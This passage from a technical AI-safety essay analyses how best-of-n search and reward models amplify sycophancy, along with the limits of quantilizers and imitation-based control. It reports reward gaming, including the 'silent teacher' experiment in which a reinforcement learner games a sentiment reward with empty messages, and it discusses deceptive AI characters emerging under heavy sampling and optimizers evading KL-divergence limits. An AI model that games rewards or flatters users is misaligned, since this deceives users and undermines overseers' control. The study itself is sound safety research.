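$$\text{change in agreement} = n\,p\,(1-p)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\,n-1} \mid \text{agrees}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Q^{\,n-1} \mid \text{corrects}\big]\Big).$$

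The bracketed term compares how highly the scorer ranks agreeing replies and corrections, with more weight on the top of the ranking as $n$ grows. Search makes the system more sycophantic if agreeing replies rank higher, and less sycophantic if corrections do.

Suppose the model agrees 30% of the time, and the share of agreeing replies rises steadily from 20% at the bottom of the scorer's ranking to 40% at the top. Choosing the better of two replies raises agreement to 33%, and choosing the best of 12 raises it to 38%. More draws cannot raise it above 40%. If the ranking is reversed, the best of 12 agrees only 22% of the time.

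The factor $p(1-p)$ measures how much the model's replies vary. It is largest when the model agrees half the time, and zero when it always or never agrees. Suppose a model agrees only 1% of the time and the scorer has the same relative tilt, so that the share of agreeing replies doubles from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The best of 12 replies then agrees about 1.3% of the time. It is therefore hard to corrupt a consistent model with a mildly biased scorer or to improve it with a good one.

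Consistency gives less protection against a strongly biased scorer. If the scorer ranks the rare agreeing replies above all others, the best of 12 agrees 11% of the time. The bracketed term can't exceed 1, so the change is at most $np(1-p)$, which is another form of the n-fold bound.

To test the prediction about direction, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

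They then ran best-of-n on an instruction-tuned model that had not been through reinforcement learning. As n increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where the scorer gave agreement higher scores and fell on the others. They had measured this difference in scores on replies from a different model, so someone could do this check before running any search.

The average scores used in this check reliably predict the direction only when selection is light. When selection is heavy, a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can decide the outcome, as with over-optimization.

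The formula also explains the earlier experiments. Accuracy fell in the persuasion study because high-scoring replies were somewhat less accurate than the rest, and sycophancy fell with Claude 1.3 because high-scoring replies were somewhat less sycophantic. The direction of the change depends on how the scorer ranks the replies the model actually writes, and its size depends partly on how much those replies differ.

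### Where a scorer's preference for agreement comes from

A learned scorer gets its preferences from its training data, and a common suspicion is that people prefer replies that agree with them. Sharma and colleagues found some support for this in HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments. Other things being equal, matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

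In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined HH-RLHF and two other datasets, separating cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong. The table shows how much more often the more agreeable reply in a pair was preferred than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Dataset | All claims | Correct factual claims | Mistaken moral or interpersonal claims |
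|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowd-workers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public site) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it comes from cases where agreement is appropriate. When a user made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, people in Community Alignment slightly preferred replies that pushed back, while Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred replies that went along with the claim. A scorer trained on Chatbot Arena would therefore probably select for sycophancy in arguments about relationships or ethics, but one trained on Community Alignment might slightly reduce it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed the human judgments but did not train scorers on them.

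If most users in a dataset are right, a scorer may learn that agreement is good in general and favor replies that agree with users who are wrong. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the replies, since that person may hold the mistaken belief in the prompt. Nobody has tested this directly.

Some scorers are language models that follow written instructions instead of learning from human ratings, and these can also favour agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, chosen because they seemed likely to reward sycophancy. The instructions for "social harmony" were to reward replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They used these graders for reinforcement learning, not search. After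 training, a small Llama model wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite of each value. With 20 random values, the effect went in both directions.

In the same study, the rate of inappropriate agreement on test questions before any selection ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across 14 models. If each model had the same rate on every question, $p(1-p)$ would be about 140 times as large for the most agreeable model as for the least, and a given gap in the scorer's rankings would have about 140 times the effect. The true ratio may be smaller, because a model with a rate near 50% might always agree on some questions and never on others, in which case selection could change very little.

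### Correcting the scorer

If the scorer favours agreement with false beliefs, a designer can subtract a penalty from the score of every reply that agrees with one. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops reinforcement learning from making a model more sycophantic. They cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which such a penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling.

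The penalty requires a way to detect when a reply agrees with the user. This is difficult because a reply can endorse a belief through what it leaves out, or seem neutral while gently supporting it. A search that penalises obvious agreement will favour replies whose agreement the detector misses. The designer also has to know which of the user's beliefs are false, and the hardest misconceptions in Sharma and colleagues' test were the ones to which Claude 2 assigned the highest probability of being true.

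## How far the imitated prior can be trusted

A designer who can't fix a scorer can still limit its influence on the output. If every candidate comes from a model that imitates decent people (the prior), and the search only mildly favours high scores, the system should behave almost as safely as those people do, however bad the scorer is. This is the strongest argument that search can be safe, and Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned it into a theorem. The theorem bounds how much more likely harm can be with search than under the prior alone. Most of the disagreement is about whether harm is rare under the prior, which the theorem doesn't show.

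### Taylor's quantilizer

Taylor's proposal, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises, is the quantilizer. It starts from a distribution that people trust, ranks the outputs by score, and picks one at random from the top fraction q:

$$\text{new}(y) = \begin{cases}\text{prior}(y)/q & \text{if } y \text{ is in the top fraction } q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When q is 1, this is plain imitation. As q shrinks towards 0, it becomes a search for the highest-scoring output the prior can produce.

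Let $h(y)$ be the harm that an output does and that the score leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so

$$\sum_y \text{new}(y)\,h(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_y \text{prior}(y)\,h(y).$$

Expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be under the prior, even if the scorer is bad.

MIRI's example is an AI system whose goal is to make money on the stock market and whose designers forgot to mention market crashes. Suppose one in a million of the trading plans people would come up with causes a crash costing $1 billion and the others do no harm, so the average harm is $1,000 per plan. If the crash is also the most profitable plan, a maximizer chooses it every time. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses it once in 100,000 times, for an average harm of $10,000, and a 0.01-quantilizer once in 10,000 times, for $100,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares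 this to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple, without having to inspect the apples individually.

Best-of-n sampling with n = 1/q, like a q-quantilizer, never makes an output more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the prior. A comment under the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends it as simpler and almost as good. The best of 100 draws falls outside the top 1% about 37% of the time, whereas a 0.01-quantilizer never does. The quantilizer therefore ends up further from the prior (4.6 nats, against at most 3.6), but it has the highest average score possible under the 100-fold limit.

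Taylor proved that this is the best anyone can do without knowing more about the harms. If a designer knows only that harm is never negative and that its average under the prior is below some level, any output might be the one that carries the harm. The only protection is to cap how much more likely each output can become than it was under the prior. The highest expected score under that cap comes from raising the probabilities of the top-ranked outputs to the limit.

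The search must also not influence which candidates are generated. A parent commenting on the same post, whose children earn points for trying new foods and want credit for trivial variations on old ones, asked whether a clever system could likewise fill the top of the ranking with thousands of variants of one dangerous plan. The reply was that the system doesn't choose the candidates, because they come from a learned approximation to what people would do. That is true of best-of-n, but the reply fails for an evolutionary loop, where earlier winners help to shape later candidates.

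### When unscored benefits hide the harm

A commenter on another forum post, *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, noted that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden harm has no upper limit. In fact, the guarantee only requires the average harm under the prior to be finite. But if someone values a catastrophe at −10¹⁵ and the prior causes one time in a billion, the average harm is a million, and a guarantee of at most 100 million offers little reassurance.

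The assumption that hidden effects are never good matters more in practice. Suppose half of the prior's plans include safety checks that add 1,000 of value, the other half skip the checks and do 1,000 of damage, and the score counts neither effect. The average hidden effect is zero, so the prior looks harmless. Skipping the checks saves resources, so those plans score higher and a 0.5-quantilizer picks only them. The average hidden effect is then −1,000, although doubling the prior's average, as the bound for a 0.5-quantilizer does, would give zero.

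Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, works out what remains of the theorem in such cases. If the unscored benefit of any action is at most c, and the average hidden effect under the prior is no worse than −k, then the hidden effect under a q-quantilizer is no worse than

$$-\frac{k}{q} - \frac{1-q}{q}\,c.$$

In the example, k is 0, c is 1,000 and q is 0.5, which gives exactly −1,000. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, every strategy except exact imitation can do arbitrarily badly. This seems like the realistic case for an AI system with open-ended tasks, since much of what careful people do is good in ways that nobody has written into a score.

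Carey also ran small experiments on three simple control tasks and games, each with a flawed score. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned forward. Reinforcement learning on that score produced a robot that leaned and fell over. The quantilizers were networks trained to imitate only the top-scoring human demonstrations, so the experiments didn't test search over a frozen model. They beat the reinforcement learners on true performance in all three tasks. The 0.01-quantilizer was also substantially better at hopping than a plain imitator, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task where the theorem applied, because hidden effects could not be positive there.

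### Many decisions in a row

MIRI acknowledges in its summary that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This happens because the effect of each selection compounds, as described earlier for stepwise search. Ten decisions with q at 0.1 can make a particular series of actions ten billion times as likely as under the prior.

As with stepwise search, this matters only for harms that build up over several decisions, such as a series of trades that together corner a market. If each day's harm depends only on that day's trades, the total harm is still at most ten times the prior's. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to a standard mathematical model of repeated decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. But the extension generalizes repeated games in which costs are independent.

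A system can avoid compounding by quantilizing once over complete plans. It then has to find a good complete plan by sampling, which takes much more compute, and this is the main reason some people have lost interest in the idea. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, predicts that methods that limit how strongly an agent optimizes will hold back useful planning as much as harmful planning, and so won't be worth using. Whether they are worth using probably depends on the task. A 0.01-quantilizer loses nothing where one draw in 100 is correct and an exact checker is available, but it's close to useless where good answers are one in a billion.

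### Whose behaviour a rare output imitates

*Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions come from, and the obvious answer today is a language model. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests prompting one with a statement that the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish some task, followed by a description of how they intend to do it, then returning the best of many samples.

A single sample gives roughly what a random good person would do, or sometimes what a person who only believes themselves to be good would do. It won't take over the world or solve hard problems in quantum chemistry, because the prior rarely produces either. With many samples, the selected one might be the work of a biologist on the best day of their life, a biologist more capable than any who exists, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist. The training text includes plenty of fiction about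 deceptive AIs, and a model that has learned to continue any document has learned to continue that fiction too.

The n-fold bound still applies to the deceptive character, but this case is close to the worst the bound allows, because a plan written to impress the reader will tend to get a top score. *Embedded Agency* adds that adversaries arising from a system's own optimization appear only once that optimization is powerful enough, so tests with a few samples would probably miss them. Changing the prompt is riskier still, because asking for the work of an "extremely capable" person can raise the probability of a non-human character by any factor, and no bound on selection limits that increase.

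The post concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model, since whatever makes quantilizing more powerful also makes it more dangerous. It also takes a lot of computation. A thousand draws give only about ten bits of selection, and the post suggests that training a bigger model for longer would probably be a better use of the computation.

One reply was that this misses the purpose of quantilizers. They were meant to be safer than systems that maximize a score without any model of human behaviour, in cases where the training distribution is safe and mild filtering is enough. They were never meant to be safer than the prior. The same commenter thought the statistical trade-off was fairly unimportant compared with the danger that the training distribution isn't safe. This reply seems right, but it means the argument for safety depends almost entirely on the prior.

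### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

Even if the people being imitated would never do a certain harmful thing in any situation, a model trained on a finite record of their behaviour will still give it some probability. Cohen and colleagues show that an optimizer can exploit that probability.

A system that stays close to an imitation-learned model can still be far from the people the model imitates, partly because of how training measures error. Training penalizes a model heavily for giving low probability to things people do, but hardly at all for giving a little probability to things they never do. If the model gives 0.1% to an act that people never commit, this adds only 0.001 nats to the KL divergence of the people from the model. A system that always commits the act has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the model, but an infinite divergence from the people.

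The main theorem is about an idealized imitator that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how people choose their actions. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so simpler hypotheses get more weight, and the imitator updates the weights as it observes people. Write $K(\cdot)$ for the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before, such as the first time an action would send an email to the White House, and let $U$ be the optimizer's goal. Then for any target value $v$ below the best achievable, once $E$ happens there is a policy π that does better than $v$ and satisfies

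$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{imitator}) \;<\; d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi)\ \text{ bits.}$$

ξ is the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far. The policy's program needs the product $v\xi$ to determine when it has searched far enough for a good plan. The constant $d$ covers the search code and doesn't depend on the event or on how long the system has been running. The result means that when something new and easy to describe happens, an optimizer can pursue a simple goal almost perfectly while staying close to the imitator, no matter how safe the people were.

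The proof gives every hypothesis a twin that predicts exactly the same behaviour until $E$ happens, and from then on predicts that people will pursue $U$. The twin's program is Δ bits longer, where Δ is the sum on the right-hand side above, so it starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight. Observations before $E$ cannot change this ratio, because both hypotheses predict them equally well. When $E$ happens, the twins therefore hold at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight. An optimizer that behaves as the twins predict incurs a one-time penalty of at most Δ bits for the switch.

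If Δ were 20, the imitator would give the behaviour at least a one-in-a-million chance, and the optimizer could adopt it permanently using 13.9 nats of KL divergence. An optimizer with a fixed KL budget can also save its budget by imitating people faithfully until a suitable event occurs.

Cohen and colleagues, who don't blame KL divergence for this, show that total variation distance would be worse even with a perfect imitator. That distance measures the largest difference in the probability of any event, so under a limit of 1%, a system could, 1% of the time, do something people never do.

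### Why more data barely helps

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the theorem. More data can help only by including more of the simple events, so that the simplest event yet to occur is more complex. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Their proof uses the time itself as the event. A record has never reached its current length before, and some lengths are very easy to describe. There is always a power of two between the current length and double that length, and describing it takes little more than writing down the exponent. The exponent is about 20 for a record of a million steps, which takes five binary digits to write, and about 40 for a record a million times longer, which takes six.

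This trick can only affect real systems that keep track of the time, but Cohen and colleagues point to a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after training on enormous datasets. The more serious gap between the idealization and real systems is that no language model considers every possible program. They acknowledge this, but defend the idealization by arguing that a problem with perfectly careful reasoning should make people wary of systems that get closer to it.

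### The silent teacher

They also looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, which had been trained only to predict text. The model played a student in a written conversation. A second system, trained by reinforcement learning, played the teacher by adjusting the same model's token probabilities. Its reward for each turn was a separate sentiment classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's reply was. The network's design limited the teacher's total KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

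The teacher learned to send empty messages. An empty message tends to get an empty reply, which counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent turns use so few tokens that many fit into one conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early on to establish the silence, after which each further empty message used very little. It also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more turns. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the teacher to change the spacing or force the student to stay silent, but the teacher still used almost all of it to move towards silence.

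GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Original model against 10-nat teacher | original, 84.7% | original, 71.0% |
| Original model against 20-nat teacher | original, 88.7% | original, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher against 20-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make an event with a probability of one in 22,000 certain. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the teacher in their experiment diverged more from the people in the training data than from the model that imitates those people, as the theory predicts.

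Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the same total divergence budget halved the average divergence per token. Empty messages were still about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and they were more frequent with 20. Developers who track divergence per token could therefore miss a change of this kind.

The experiment had only three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, and the researchers discarded one of the four because its teacher had not learned to get much reward. Silence was simple, but not because it was optimal, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that near-optimal behaviour tends to be simple. Language models are also known to continue patterns in the prompt, which would make silence likely after a few empty turns whether or not the model resembles a careful Bayesian. In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter compared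 the result to adversarial examples, in which a tiny change to an image fools a classifier. The commenter suggested also checking whether a summary of the output looks normal, since "the teacher never spoke" is strange even if every token was likely.

### From reinforcement learning to search

Reinforcement learning can use its whole KL budget on one rare kind of behaviour, but a single round of best-of-n can't unless n is very large, because of the n-fold bound. Suppose the original model would produce a persistently silent teacher in one conversation in 22,000. A scorer that ranked silence highest, choosing among 100 complete conversations, would select the silent teacher at most once in 220 times. The KL limit of best-of-n reaches 10 nats at about 60,000 draws, where the scorer would select the silent teacher 93% of the time. Reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion draws.

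This is a real advantage of search. Any realistic description of a goal, an event and a planning procedure would surely take more than 20 bits. If it took 100, the theorem would guarantee the behaviour a probability of only one in 10³⁰. At that probability, an optimizer could adopt the behaviour by diverging 69 nats from the model, but no feasible number of draws would find it. The theorem gives only a minimum, though, and a real model's probability for a simple bad behaviour may be far higher, as it seems to have been for silence.

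Stepwise search loses much of this advantage. Suppose the model writes an empty message once in 1,000 turns, but 10% of the time when the previous message was empty. Over 30 turns without search, 3% of conversations would contain an empty message. If a program chose the best of 12 candidates at each turn and the scorer always ranked empty messages first, 30% would, and an empty message would be followed by another 72% of the time. Once search has started the pattern, the frozen model's own tendency to continue it helps keep it going.

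The theorem also changes what Taylor's guarantee means. A quantilizer multiplies the harm rate of the model, not that of the people the model imitates. In a new situation, the model's rate can be above zero even when the people's rate is zero.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues take their proposed remedy from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, in which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda designed an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. The imitator keeps every hypothesis about the demonstrator that still has a reasonable share of the weight. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

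| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the report | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Ask for another day | 30% | 40% | 34% | 30% |
| Delete the records | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Hand over to the demonstrator | – | – | – | 10% |

An ordinary imitator that gave the three hypotheses equal weight would delete the records once in every 300 draws. If a scorer favoured deletion, best-of-n with 1,000 draws from it would find deletion 96% of the time, whereas the cautious imitator never proposes it.

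If the true hypothesis is among those the imitator keeps, the lowest probability that any of them gives an action can't exceed the true one. So the imitator, acting on its own, is never more likely to take an action than the demonstrator is, and any system within a given KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the demonstrator. The n-fold bound also carries over, so the best of n unassisted proposals is harmful at most n times as often as the demonstrator's own actions. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

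The imitator keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of the hypotheses ranked at or above it. If the truth starts with weight $w$, it stays on the list forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$. A smaller α is therefore safer, but it keeps more hypotheses in play and leads to more requests for help. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

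$$\text{(number of actions)} \times \alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

Because the sum is finite, requests must eventually become rare, but the bound is extremely loose. With two actions, $w$ at one in 1,000 and α at one in 100,000, it would allow the imitator to ask for help at every step for the first 48 quintillion steps. The theorem mentioned at the start of the report, that events unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator, is also loose. With the same values and 1,000 steps, it is useful only for events rarer than one in a number with over 100 million digits.

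In a toy simulation, the imitator did far better than the bounds. It learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency by imitating an employee, starting with 531,441 hypotheses about that employee's habits. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average. Only three-eighths of those steps involved a client, so it asked for help on about 4% of the steps that required a decision. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

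Commenters on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the method, mainly discussed whether this could scale up. One described a bad case in which each of N hypotheses is catastrophically wrong about a different decision. The imitator then has to ask about all N decisions, and for a model of a real person N could be astronomically large. A reply from the paper's side called this preposterous in the real world, because most wrong hypotheses would make mistakes early and drop out together. Another commenter sketched a version for simple cases, in which the number of requests depends mainly on the ratio of the malign hypotheses' weight to the true one's. The first commenter thought there was a significant chance that this ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, and the thread didn't resolve the question.

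Nobody has found a workable way to build this imitator at the scale of a language model, and efficient learning methods tend to run one hypothesis rather than thousands. Cohen and colleagues say that an ensemble of models might be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to recommend one where catastrophes are possible, since every member could miss the same hypothesis. Someone must also be available to answer the imitator's queries, and waiting for an answer isn't always safe. The guarantee also assumes that the true hypothesis is among those the imitator considers, which is rarely realistic when it imitates a human.

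Even a perfect imitator would limit what search can achieve. A commenter on the silent-teacher paper argued that people can recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if no person would have taken the steps towards it. An imitator that refuses to do anything people might not do would rule out many such steps. Cohen and colleagues accept this, and say their approach leads to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but not to the best performance possible.

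### Putting the caution in the scorer

Some newer work leaves the prior unchanged and lowers the scores of unfamiliar outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for best-of-n by penalizing responses about which the scorer is uncertain, and tests it on maths and reasoning problems. This method is much easier to build than the cautious imitator. It protects against the scorer's mistakes on atypical outputs, but it doesn't penalize harmful outputs that look familiar.

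*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) applies a similar idea to an agent that maximizes reward. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's beliefs allow for a reward of −L, where L is large. Suppose L is 100 and familiar behaviour reliably earns 0.8. The agent would then reject a new plan that might earn 1 if it saw even a 0.2% chance of −100. When the agent's predicted value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor. It also follows a mentor at random times to learn, and does so less and less often.

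Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor almost all of the time. They also prove that if a kind of event is simple enough, the agent's own optimizing never causes it before a mentor has. The mentor needs to know one safe action in each situation but doesn't have to recognize every dangerous one. The agent, like the idealized imitator, can't be computed exactly. Its safety guarantee also doesn't cover harms that take a long program to describe.
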